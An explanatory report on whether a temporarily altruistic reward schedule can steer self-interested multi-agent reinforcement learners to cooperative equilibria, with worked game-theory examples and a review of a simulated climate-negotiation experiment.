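# Temporary altruism as reward shaping: can it guide self-interested learners to cooperative equilibria?

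## Self-interested learners, multiple equilibria and the altruism weight

Temporary altruism is a method for training several artificial agents that learn at the same time in a shared environment. Early in training, each agent's reward mixes its own payoff with the group's average payoff. The designer then slowly lowers the weight on the group average until each agent learns only from its own payoff. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) proposed the method for simulated climate negotiations in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*.

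The method belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error alongside one another. Groups of such learners often settle into one way of behaving when another available to them would leave them all better off. Game theory distinguishes two reasons for this, and a temporary change of reward can address only one of them.

### Games and equilibria

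*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines a game as a set of players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' strategies. A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would earn its player more against what the others are doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing its strategy alone. A strategy is dominant if it is the best response whatever the others do.

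A Nash equilibrium is stable, but it can still be a poor outcome. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change would make one player better off without making another worse off. Many Nash equilibria are not Pareto-efficient, and in many Pareto-efficient outcomes some player could gain by changing strategy alone.

The core is a stricter standard. It contains the outcomes for which no group of players, or single player, could make all its members better off by acting on its own. Suppose two players can each get 2 alone, and can together reach an outcome that gives 10 to the first and nothing to the second. If no other outcome has a higher total, this one is Pareto-efficient, but it lies outside the core because the second player does better alone. Any method that starts by maximising the group average may therefore select an outcome that some players have good reason to reject.

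### Greed and fear in three small games

Most of the theory rests on three two-player games in which each player either cooperates or defects. A player receives R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) sorts the games by two payoff differences. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting when its partner defects.

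On their definition a game is a social dilemma if R is greater than P, than S and than the average of T and S, while greed or fear or both are positive. Their standard examples have these payoffs:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | one cooperates, the other defects |
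| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is dominant, so two selfish players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. In Chicken, the motive to defect is greed alone, because a player gains by exploiting a cooperator but does better to give way to a defector. In the Stag Hunt, the motive is fear alone. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who turns up alone gets the worst payoff in the game, while foraging is safe.

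### How learners miss a good equilibrium

An independent learner runs an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm and treats the other learners as part of its environment. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) point out in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that this environment keeps changing, because the same action in the same situation leads to different results once the others have changed their behaviour. If independent learners settle on fixed, non-random strategies, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

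Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, show how the choice comes about with a simple model of belief. Let p be the probability that a player assigns to its partner hunting. Hunting then pays at least as well as foraging if pR + (1 − p)S is no smaller than pT + (1 − p)P. Solving for p gives a critical belief

p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

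If both players start above p*, they hunt, see each other hunt, grow more confident and keep hunting. If both start below it, they see each other forage, grow less confident and keep foraging. When one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule. The starting points that lead to a given equilibrium form its basin of attraction.

With the payoffs in the table, p* is 1/2 and the two basins are equally large. If the payoff for hunting alone drops from 0 to −8, p* rises to 9/10, even though the payoffs at the two equilibria stay the same. Mutual hunting is still payoff-dominant, since it gives every player a higher payoff, but mutual foraging is now risk-dominant, which means it is the safer choice for players unsure of each other and has the larger basin. A little doubt is then enough to make one player forage, which gives the other player reason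 to doubt too.

This is the first of the two problems, in which the learners fail to reach a good equilibrium that selfish players would have no reason to leave. The Prisoner's Dilemma poses the second problem. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium for selfish players, because either learner could raise its payoff by defecting while the other cooperates.

For an intervention that will end, Chicken belongs with the Prisoner's Dilemma because greed is positive in both games, so mutual cooperation will not hold among selfish players who choose once. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, group the games differently. They call the Prisoner's Dilemma a strict dilemma, because defection always pays, and call Chicken and the Stag Hunt partial dilemmas, because defection pays only against some of the partner's choices. That grouping makes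 sense for their purpose, but the sign of greed matters more when the intervention is temporary.

The assumption that players choose only once matters. If the same players meet repeatedly and their strategies can depend on past play, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Willis and colleagues explain that a known last round prevents this, because cooperation fails in that round, therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Endless repetition allows cooperation but also creates infinitely many other equilibria. A long-running environment may therefore turn the second problem into the first, with many bad equilibria beside the good ones.

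### The reward formula

With N agents, let r_i be agent i's own payoff. During training the agent receives instead

r_i' = (1 − α) r_i + α (r_1 + … + r_N)/N.

The altruism weight α runs from 0, where the agent is selfish, to 1, where every agent receives the same team reward. The formula predates its use in a schedule. Apt and Schäfer trace it to 2008 work by Chen and Kempe, and economists had discussed similar models before that.

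An altruism schedule starts with α near 1 and lowers it to 0. The idea is that agents with nearly the same reward have almost no conflict of interest, so they should find an outcome with a high total reward. As α falls, they should move to a nearby equilibrium of the selfish game.

Mixing redistributes reward among the agents without changing the total. Summed over all agents, the first term is (1 − α) times the total payoff and the second is α times the total payoff, so the training rewards add up to the total payoff. If two agents earn 4 and 0, then at α = 1/2 their training rewards are 3 and 1. An agent that earned the group average keeps the same reward. In a symmetric game, players who make identical choices earn identical payoffs, so R and P are the same at every α, and only T and S change.

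In a two-player game, an altruism weight of α puts a weight of a = α/2 on the partner's payoff. This lowers the temptation payoff to T − a(T − S) and raises the sucker's payoff to S + a(T − S), so greed and fear both shrink by a(T − S). At α = 1, both payoffs equal (T + S)/2. R exceeds that average in every social dilemma as Baumann and colleagues define it, so greed is then negative and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

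Fear can persist even under a full team reward (α = 1). In the Stag Hunt with S = −8, the average of T and S is −2.5, well below the 1 that each player gets when both forage. Either forager would therefore lose by being the first to hunt, so the bad equilibrium remains. A common reward removes the conflict between the agents but may not solve their coordination problem, which is a gap in the reasoning behind the schedule. Willis and colleagues exclude such cases by definition, since they count a game as a social dilemma only if each switch to cooperation raises the total payoff, whatever the others do.

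### One agent in three notations

Researchers commonly write the same mixture in three ways. Willis and colleagues use s, the share of its own reward that an agent keeps, with the rest split equally among the others. Peysakhovich and Lerer use the two-player weight a. Every entry in the last column of the table describes the same agent in a two-player game.

| Symbol | Training reward | Selfish | Team reward | Example |
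|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | (1 − α) × own + α × group average | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| s | s × own + (1 − s)/(N − 1) × sum of the others | 1 | 1/N | 3/4 |
| a | (1 − a) × own + a × partner's | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In the α formula, an agent's own payoff has weight 1 − α directly and α/N through the group average. Adding these weights gives s = 1 − α + α/N, so α = N(1 − s)/(N − 1). Each other agent's payoff has weight α/N, so a = α/2 for two players.

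In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, Willis and colleagues found that players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting when each keeps 3/4 of its reward, which corresponds to α = 1/2 and a = 1/4. The formulas for greed and fear give the same result. T − S is 4, so a weight of 1/4 reduces both greed and fear from 1 to 0.

The same α puts less weight on each partner in a larger group. At α = 1/2, an agent in a pair puts weight 1/4 on the other player, but an agent in a group of seven puts only 1/14 on each of the other six and 4/7 on itself. Papers also define α differently. Peysakhovich and Lerer use α for what the table calls a, so their 0.5 is a full team reward. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) applies α to the sum of all payoffs instead of the average. Apt and Schäfer prove that such versions are equivalent after conversion,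 because the resulting rewards differ only by a positive factor, which changes nobody's best response.

Willis and colleagues use the s notation for a binding contract under which players actually hand over part of their earnings. Temporary altruism, by contrast, changes only the training signal. The environment's payoffs stay the same and remain the measure of how well the agents have done.

### Reward shaping and the return to zero

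Reward shaping means adding to an agent's reward to guide its learning. The agent may learn to collect the added reward and neglect the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this for a single agent. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s', where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Over a whole run, the potential added when the agent arrives at a state cancels the potential subtracted when it leaves, so only the starting state's potential remains. The agent's actions can't change that potential, so the best policy stays the best.

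Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several agents, showing that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. It can still affect which equilibrium the learners reach, because it changes what they try first. In their test, two agents could take a safe 9 or attempt to coordinate for 10, at the risk of −10 if their actions did not match. Unshaped learners reached the best equilibrium in 72% of runs. Well-chosen potentials raised this to 100%, while potentials that favoured miscoordination lowered it to 0%, with the agents settling for the safe 9. Other agents received bonuses that were not potential-based, including a large one for miscoordinating. They learned to miscoordinate, which was not an equilibrium of the original game.

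Altruistic mixing is not potential-based. A one-shot game has a single state, so potentials could only add the same constant to every payoff, whereas mixing raises S and lowers T. Changing α during training would not by itself disqualify it, since Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that potentials can change throughout training without altering the equilibria. *ARMS* (2026) states that rewards preserve the Nash equilibria if they preserve every agent's best responses, but altruistic mixing is meant to change those responses.

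Altruism can make equilibria better or worse. Chen and colleagues studied congestion games, in which players choose among resources, such as roads, whose cost rises with the number of users. When costs rise linearly, the total cost of the worst equilibrium can be up to 2.5 times the optimum if players are selfish, and up to 3 times if they are entirely altruistic. For the best equilibrium, the upper bound falls from 2 times the optimum to 1. An altruistic player rejects switches that would help it but hurt others more, so more combinations of strategies become stable, including bad ones.

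When α returns to 0, the game has its original rewards again, and therefore its original best responses and equilibria. Agents that keep training until they settle can settle only where selfish agents could have settled without the schedule. A completed schedule is therefore a tool for equilibrium selection, which *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) describes as bringing learners to the equilibrium with the highest welfare within a fixed set. That is enough in the Stag Hunt, but it can't help in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In other games with several equilibria, some better than others, the outcome depends on which basin of attraction the agents are in when α reaches 0. Equilibria that exist only at intermediate values of α may have drawn them towards a worse outcome than they would have reached without the schedule.

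## The climate negotiation experiment that tried the schedule

Heitzig and colleagues tried temporary altruism on simulated countries that negotiate over greenhouse gas emissions. Cutting emissions costs the country that does it, while every country shares the benefit, so selfish countries cut too little. If each country chose its emissions once, the game would have only one equilibrium, so a schedule of altruism could not change the outcome after it ended. The team's main proposal was a negotiation procedure that adds many equilibria, some of them efficient. They hoped a period of altruism would lead the learners to one of the efficient ones, but the schedules they tried brought no significant improvement.

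### The challenge and its learners

The team did this work for AI4ClimateCooperation, a competition to design negotiation rules under which self-interested countries would cooperate. Zhang, Williams and colleagues supplied the entrants with RICE-N, a simulation of the climate and the world economy with 27 fictitious regions, each controlled by a learning agent (*AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, 2022). Every five simulated years, the regions negotiate, then set their savings, trade, tariffs and mitigation rate, which is the share of emissions they avoid. Entrants could change the negotiation stage but not the climate and economic models.

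The organisers also supplied the learning algorithms, and Heitzig and colleagues worked with one built on A2C (advantage actor-critic). An A2C agent estimates how much reward to expect from its current situation, and becomes more likely to repeat an action that turned out better than the estimate. In the supplied version, all regions share one neural network and differ only in the information they feed into it. The agents choose from a fixed set of values for each action, so a region might pick a mitigation rate of 0.5 or 0.6 but nothing in between.

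A competition rule probably explains why α had to end at zero. Zhang and colleagues required every entrant to show that each agent pursued its own long-term reward, so that any gain for the world came from the negotiation rules and not from more altruistic countries. Heitzig and colleagues also understood that they were not supposed to change the learning algorithm, and the only modification to it that they tested was the temporary change of reward.

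### Promises with conditions

Under the team's Conditional Commitment Mechanism, each country submits a list of offers. Each offer pairs an action with a condition, such as mitigating at least 20% if global mitigation reaches 30%. The mechanism finds the combinations of actions in which every country's action is covered by an offer whose condition holds, and picks the largest one. Each country must then do at least its part of that combination.

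Heitzig and colleagues give an example with four countries. Country A passes a law offering one gigatonne of cuts for every two made worldwide, up to ten a year. B, C and D then pass laws offering eight gigatonnes each if the world total reaches 30. Cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8 add up to 34, which meets every condition, so all four laws take effect without a treaty. Making no cuts at all would also be consistent with the four laws, so the countries act only because the mechanism picks the largest consistent combination.

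The theory behind the mechanism concerns strong Nash equilibria, in which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. The outcomes of these equilibria are exactly those in the core. Ordinary Nash equilibria are far more numerous. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, a 2025 article on the mechanism, proves that an outcome can arise in an ordinary equilibrium if and only if it leaves no player worse off than selfish play. That includes the outcome in which nobody promises anything. Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, makes the same point about a later version of the mechanism. Learners that change strategy one at a time can therefore get stuck at many different equilibria, and a temporary change of reward might in principle move them to a better one.

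### A game with two countries

To see how well the supplied algorithm learned, Heitzig and colleagues also ran it in a much simpler game. With N countries, country i receives

Π_i = 1 − γμ_i² − 2βN + 2β(μ_1 + … + μ_N).

The 1 is country i's production. Its mitigation μ_i lies between 0 and 1 and costs γμ_i², so each additional unit costs more than the last. Each unit of mitigation by any country reduces every country's climate damage by 2β.

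A selfish country mitigates until the cost of a little more mitigation, 2γμ_i, equals its own benefit, 2β, which gives μ_i = β/γ. The benefit to the whole group is N times as large, so the best level for the group is Nβ/γ. With the experiment's values of N = 2, β = 0.09 and γ = 0.3, selfish countries mitigate 0.3 each, for a total payoff of 1.442, while the group optimum is 0.6 each, for a total of 1.496.

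The effect of altruism follows from the same comparison. An agent with altruism weight α puts a weight of 1 − α + α/N on its own payoff, and so on its own costs. The benefit of its mitigation reaches all countries equally, and its weights on all the payoffs add up to 1, so the benefit counts as 2β whatever α is. Altruism works here purely by making an agent's own costs count for less. Setting 2γμ(1 − α + α/N) equal to 2β gives

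μ(α) = β / [γ(1 − α + α/N)].

| α | Mitigation per country without offers | Total payoff | Gain per country from agreeing on 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.496 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.490 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.472 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.442 | 0.027 |

Without the mechanism, this is the only equilibrium at each α, because a country's best mitigation level does not depend on what the other country does. As α falls, mitigation drops from 0.6 back to 0.3, so the altruistic phase has no lasting effect. In larger groups, most of the drop comes early. With 27 countries and β/γ small enough for the optimum to be feasible, the optimum is 27 times the selfish level, but at α = 1/2 the countries mitigate less than twice the selfish level.

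With the mechanism, both countries can offer to mitigate 0.6 if average mitigation is at least 0.6. Each then earns 0.748. If one offers less, the average falls short of 0.6, the other's promise lapses, and both go back to choosing for themselves and earn 0.721 each. A country that offers more than 0.6 pays for the extra mitigation but gets nothing more from its partner. Neither can gain by changing its offer alone, so the two offers are a Nash equilibrium, even for selfish players.

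By the same reasoning, matching offers are an equilibrium at any level from 0.3 to 0.9. At 0.9, the agreement is so costly that both countries are back at 0.721. Only matching offers at 0.6 give the highest total. Heitzig and colleagues devised the schedule for this kind of choice among equilibria.

### The argument for the schedule

The team reasoned that near α = 1 the agents have no conflict, so they should find the maximum of their shared objective. They argued that this maximum is Pareto-efficient and therefore lies in or near the core. As α falls slowly, they expected the agents to stay close to it and remain efficient.

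A shared objective removes the conflict. In the two-country game it even removes the need to coordinate on mitigation, since a level of 0.6 is best at α = 1 whatever the other country does. Coordinating on offers is harder. Heitzig and colleagues noticed that exploring agents sometimes agreed to mitigate more than was optimal. To lower mitigation without losing the agreement, a country must first add a smaller offer and then withdraw the larger one. The smaller offer has no effect while the larger one stands, so an agent learning by trial and error gets no reward for adding it, even when all agents want the same outcome.

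The team tried to make such moves easier to learn. In one variant, each country ranked its offers, and the mechanism gave weight to the ranking instead of always picking the largest combination. This improved results somewhat with few players but not with many, because a single bad ranking could push the agreement above the efficient level. The team then replaced that step with an automatic vote based on the rankings. In another variant, countries could swap their favourite offer for an average of everyone else's.

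Whether independent learners find the maximum of a shared objective depends on the algorithm, and they often fail to. In one environment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), a group of agents that shared their rewards collected less in total than a single agent could, which the study attributes to the difficulty of coordination. A shared reward is also a noisier signal, because it varies with what everyone else does. Heitzig and colleagues do not report how much their agents were earning at the end of the altruistic phase, so readers cannot tell whether the agents missed the optimum or found it and then lost it.

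An efficient outcome is not always in the core, because the outcome with the highest total payoff can leave a player worse off than selfish play would. An acceptable outcome is not guaranteed to exist nearby either.

The 2025 article on the mechanism includes a case of this kind. Three countries differ in how much climate change hurts them and in how cheaply they can cut emissions. Country i's welfare is β_i Q − q_i²/(2γ_i), where q_i is its own cut and Q the total. The damage factors β are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the γ values, which are higher where cuts are cheaper, are 2, 1 and 1.5. From these numbers one can work out the following payoffs:

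| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish play | 5.5 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 24.1 |
| Highest total welfare | 0 | 20.3 | 25.3 | 45.6 |

Country 1 suffers least from climate change and can cut emissions most cheaply, so under the plan with the highest total payoff it cuts the most and benefits the least. The article places this plan outside the core, but adds that an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the mechanism could still sustain it. The second claim cannot be right with these numbers, because the article's own theorem requires that every country get at least its selfish payoff, and country 1 gets 0 instead of 5.5. Agents trained on the group average would move directly toward this plan, and country 1 would have good reason to abandon it once α fell.

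This could matter a great deal in RICE-N, whose regions differ widely in population, wealth and technology. It doesn't explain the result in the two-country game, where the countries are identical and both gain from the optimum.

The last step of the argument fails because agents can reach the right outcome with strategies that will not sustain it when α falls. Heitzig and colleagues point out that all points in the core are Nash equilibria of the mechanism, but this means only that, for each such outcome, some set of offers that produces it is an equilibrium. Other offers can produce the same outcome without being an equilibrium. For example, if both countries promise 0.6 unconditionally, they get the same mitigation and payoffs as with matching conditions, but a selfish country would go back on the unconditional promise.

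### What the team found

Without the schedule, the learners ended at a total payoff of about 1.47, roughly halfway between the selfish and optimal payoffs. Heitzig and colleagues were disappointed because they considered the game "almost trivial" and a much simpler learning rule had quickly reached efficient outcomes in earlier work. The learners still did significantly better than they would have without negotiation.

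We can't tell from the total how the countries behaved. Both could have mitigated about 0.39, both could have overshot to about 0.81, or one could have mitigated 0.6 while the other free-rode at 0.3. The total could also be an average over runs that reached the optimum and runs that never left selfish play.

The team then tested several altruism schedules, all of which held α at zero for the last third of training so that the agents had time to settle as selfish players. In the appendix, they report that the schedules did not significantly improve final reward. The main text is more favourable, grouping the "temporary reward shaping trick" with two variations of the mechanism and stating that these tended to raise the level of ambition.

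Both statements can be true. The variations of the mechanism may account for the rise, or the schedule may have had an effect too small to reach significance. Higher ambition also means more mitigation, which lowers the total payoff once the countries pass 0.6. The appendix reports the schedule's effect on reward separately, so it is the better guide.

The finding is weak evidence against temporary altruism in general. The paper does not give the shapes of the schedules, the number of runs or the size of the differences. If the tests used the two-country game, a perfect schedule could have improved on 1.47 by only 0.026, less than 2% of the total, and random variation between a few runs could easily hide part of that. The team also ran the mechanism in RICE-N but judged the results too mixed to use as evidence.

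### Unsuitable learners

Heitzig and colleagues suspected the learning algorithm, the supplied version of A2C. They were unsure whether it could be expected to reach a Nash equilibrium, or which one it would reach if there were several. They had two reasons for doubt, which they repeat in a companion essay for the competition's critical track.

One is that agents choose from a fixed menu of mitigation rates. Payoffs in these games change smoothly with mitigation, so a learner that could adjust its rate by small amounts would move gradually towards the best level. An agent with a menu treats 0.5 and 0.6 as separate options and may shift probability from one rate to another that is quite far away. The team recommended a version of A2C with continuous actions. The schedule seems especially to need one, because it relies on agents following a moving equilibrium as α falls, which assumes that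 they can make small adjustments.

The other reason is that each agent treats the rest as part of its environment, even though they are all changing at once. A country that improves its offer gains nothing until the others have learned to accept it, and by then it may have stopped making that offer. The team suggested using learners that anticipate each other's next steps.

Another entry, *AI4GCC* (2023), raises a similar worry. It describes a reinforcement learner that played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against itself and quickly settled on always defecting, although better equilibria existed. Designers could therefore discard a good negotiation rule because their agents never learned to use it.

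Heitzig and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a simple rule for revising offers converges to efficient outcomes and they thought more sophisticated learners would do so even more reliably. In the 2025 article, a player following such a rule looks at everyone else's offers, picks the combination it likes best and replies with an offer built around it. Under one form of this rule, the outcome is in the core after each player has moved once. Oechssler proves convergence for players who compare possible replies to the last round and avoid those that others could exploit. A reinforcement learner, however, has to discover by trial what these players work out directly, so the proofs do not carry over to it.

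If the algorithm was at fault, the schedule might work with a better one, and the team called for a retest with more suitable algorithms. This explanation is plausible because the agents fell short of the optimum even without the schedule. But it does not show that the schedule would have helped better learners, and they would still face one of the same problems.

### Conditions that altruists have no reason to learn

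This second explanation follows from the arithmetic of Heitzig and colleagues' game, but they did not test it. Agents in the altruistic phase may learn how much to mitigate without learning to make their mitigation conditional.

At α = 1 both countries want to mitigate 0.6 whatever happens. An agreement on 0.6 therefore adds nothing to their reward (last column of the table of altruism weights), and training does not favour an offer with the right condition over one with a useless condition or none. Even at α = 0.8 the agreement is worth only 0.003 to each country, compared with 0.027 when the countries are selfish.

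If α then falls to zero while both countries promise 0.6 unconditionally, a selfish country's best reply is to mitigate 0.3, which raises its own payoff from 0.748 to 0.775 and leaves its partner with 0.694. The partner then does better by cutting back too, and both end with a payoff of 0.721. As α falls, the reward for a conditional agreement grows, so the agents may still discover one. But they would have to learn it when they are nearly or fully selfish, just as agents without a schedule do, so the altruistic phase would not have helped them learn it.

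If the agents started with matching conditional offers, they would keep making them throughout the schedule, because at every α below 1, agreeing on 0.6 is better than having no agreement. But they have almost no reason to learn such offers while α is high. A Stag Hunt doesn't have this problem, because mutual cooperation there needs no threat to sustain it.

Economists have described a similar weakness in human altruists. In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue that altruists can have trouble enforcing agreements because they are so reluctant to punish betrayal, and that altruism often invites exploitation. Their subject is families, but the two-country game can illustrate the same point. Suppose one country mitigates 0.6 and its partner free-rides at 0.3. If the first country is selfish, it can raise its own payoff from 0.694 to 0.721 by cutting its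 mitigation to 0.3, so its partner has good reason to expect it to do so. If it is fully altruistic, it considers only the two countries' combined payoff, which would drop from 1.469 to 1.442, so it prefers to keep mitigating 0.6.

Binding commitments do not solve this, because the mechanism only requires a country to do at least what it promised and cannot stop it from doing more. If an agreement falls through, an altruistic agent can still mitigate a lot, so making its offer conditional is an empty threat. In this game, the threat stops working at α = 2/3. Above that value, an agent without an agreement mitigates more than 0.45, and a selfish partner then earns more by free-riding than by matching an offer of 0.6.

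A retest could easily check this explanation. When α reaches zero, the experimenters could record the conditions attached to each agent's offers. They could also replace one agent with a fixed free-rider and see whether the other's mitigation falls. If the agents have learned only to make unconditional promises, a continuous-action algorithm alone will not make the schedule work.

### Later experiments

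Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no later test of a schedule that lowers altruism over time, though several recent studies are relevant to how such a test might be run.

A2C does not necessarily prevent cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), A2C agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when their training partners included both other learners and a varied set of simple fixed strategies, but ended in mutual defection when they trained only against one other learner. Varied partners gave the agents a reason to work out which kind of partner they faced and adapt to it.

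The same approach might help agents learn to make conditional offers. If some partners in the altruistic phase were selfish, an agent could raise even the group's total by getting them to match its mitigation, so conditional offers would be worth learning. In the two-country game, the threat behind these offers would work only if α stayed below 2/3. Agents with α that low still have partly conflicting interests, so this limit would sacrifice part of the schedule's purpose.

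*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) obtained cooperation from selfish learners by changing the rules of the agreement. Four identical countries, each with its own neural network, could propose and accept promises to cut emissions. With medium climate damage and no penalty for breaking a promise, their total reward ranged from −89.50 to −88.15 across three runs, worse than the −87.12 they would have earned from a fixed policy of equal effort. A low penalty raised the range to between −85.86 and −85.10, although countries still broke some promises. With a high penalty, they avoided ambitious promises, and the range fell to between −88.53 and −85.71. The countries kept their own rewards throughout, so their cooperation did not have to survive a change in rewards. A retest of the schedule would need to compare it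 with selfish learners under the same negotiation rules, since good rules may achieve most of the gain without altruism.

Training on a shared reward has become practical for much larger systems. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to nine language-model agents that divide up a task, giving every agent the same credit for the joint result. The groups' average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. In separate collective-action tests, however, the agents' behaviour depended on incentives and enforcement, and they did not become uniformly more cooperative. Zarov and colleagues kept the shared reward in place throughout training, so their experiment covers only the altruistic phase. It suggests that capable learners can get through that phase in demanding tasks, but their teamwork may not carry over to situations with different incentives.

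## Five small games worked through as the weight falls

The climate experiment left it unclear whether the schedule or the learners had failed. Small games with known payoffs remove that uncertainty because simple arithmetic shows what each player prefers at every altruism weight.

The payoffs of the first three games come from Baumann and colleagues, who trained learners on games of these types using an outside planner instead of altruism. The fourth belongs to a family of Stag Hunts that Peysakhovich and Lerer studied, and the fifth is new. Neither paper tests its games with a falling altruism weight, so the thresholds and worked runs are original to this report.

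### A formula for the thresholds

Suppose a player could gain x by changing its action, at a cost of y to its partner. With a weight of a on the partner's payoff, the player values the change at (1 − a)x − ay. It is indifferent when a = x/(x + y). Since a = α/2, this means

α = 2x/(x + y).

The player changes its action if α is below this threshold and keeps it if α is above. The same formula gives the threshold for a sacrifice, in which the player loses x and its partner gains y, but the player then makes the change if α is above it. If the partner gains less than the player loses, the threshold is above 1, so no altruism weight is high enough to bring about the sacrifice.

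With N agents the threshold is Nx/[(N − 1)x + y], where y is the others' total loss. A change that raises the player's payoff by 1 and lowers the others' total payoff by 3 becomes tempting below α = 1/2 in a pair, 7/9 in a group of seven and 27/29 in a group of 27. Larger groups therefore reach the threshold much earlier in a schedule.

### Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

For the Prisoner's Dilemma in the earlier table of games, the formula gives a threshold of 1/2 whether the partner cooperates or defects, which matches the result from greed and fear.

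| α | Reward for exploiting (mutual cooperation gives 3) | Reward for being exploited (mutual defection gives 1) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | cooperate |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 | cooperate |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | either |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.5 | defect |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | defect |

Cooperation is dominant when the weight is above 1/2, and defection is dominant when it is below. Below 1/2, no belief about the partner makes cooperation worthwhile, so what the players learned about each other in the altruistic phase makes no difference. Every completed schedule therefore ends with both players defecting and getting 1 each, the same outcome selfish learners reach.

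Cooperation can collapse more slowly in an experiment than in the table. At α = 0.49, defecting improves a player's reward by only 0.02, so a learner that adjusts slowly or explores at random may keep cooperating for some time. The advantage grows to 1 as α falls to 0. An experimenter who measures cooperation just as α reaches 0 could mistake this delay for lasting cooperation.

When players can cooperate partially, cooperation can disappear in stages. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* describes a game in which n players each have a dollar and can put any amount of it into a common fund. The fund multiplies contributions by k₁ up to a threshold and by a smaller number, k₂, beyond it, then pays everyone an equal share. A player contributes the full dollar only if it keeps less than k₂/n of its own reward, and contributes anything at all only if it keeps less than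 k₁/n. With four players and multipliers of 3 and 2, full contributions stop as α falls to 2/3, and partial ones stop at 1/3. Halfway through a schedule, the players would still contribute up to the threshold, but by the end they would contribute nothing.

The Chicken game in Baumann and colleagues' experiments has payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for being exploited, 3.5 for exploiting and 1 for mutual defection. Exploiting a cooperator gains a player 0.5 and lowers the partner's payoff by 1, so the threshold is 2/3. The Chicken payoffs in the earlier table of games (3, 1, 4 and 0) happen to give the same threshold.

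| α | Reward for exploiting (mutual cooperation gives 3) | Reward for being exploited (mutual defection gives 1) | Equilibrium without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | both cooperate |
| 2/3 | 3 | 2.5 | both cooperate; one defects |
| 1/3 | 3.25 | 2.25 | one defects |
| 0 | 3.5 | 2 | one defects |

After a long altruistic phase, each player is almost certain that the other will cooperate, and in Chicken that belief makes defection attractive. A selfish player defects if it puts the probability that the other cooperates above 2/3. Once α has fallen below the threshold, both players may defect at the same time, and each then gets 1. If they differ even slightly, one defects first, and the other does best to keep cooperating, because being exploited gives a higher payoff than mutual defection at every altruism weight.

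One player ends with 3.5 and the other with 2, for a total of 5.5, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation. Selfish learners without a schedule face the same two equilibria. One player will still exploit the other under a schedule, though the schedule might change which one.

The thresholds depend on how altruism enters the reward. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) mix the logarithms of the players' payoffs, so a loss counts for more when the player has little. For these Chicken payoffs, their formula converts to a threshold of about α = 0.55. Mutual cooperation would therefore last longer into the schedule, but selfish players would still abandon it.

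### Two Stag Hunts

Mutual hunting is an equilibrium at every altruism weight in both Stag Hunts, so here a schedule has something lasting to find. Whether it gets there depends on the critical belief p*, the probability of a hunting partner above which a player prefers to hunt. With altruism it becomes

p* = [P − S − a(T − S)] / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

The denominator stays the same because altruism makes hunting alone less costly and abandoning a hunting partner more costly by equal amounts.

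The milder game is the Stag Hunt from the earlier table, with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. The riskier game has R = 2, S = −2, T = 1 and P = 1.

| α | Critical belief, milder game | Critical belief, riskier game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | hunting is always best | 0.375 |

In the milder game, when α is above 2/3, players hunt whatever they expect their partner to do, so mutual foraging is no longer an equilibrium. It becomes an equilibrium again when α falls below 2/3, but by then each player has seen its partner hunt many times.

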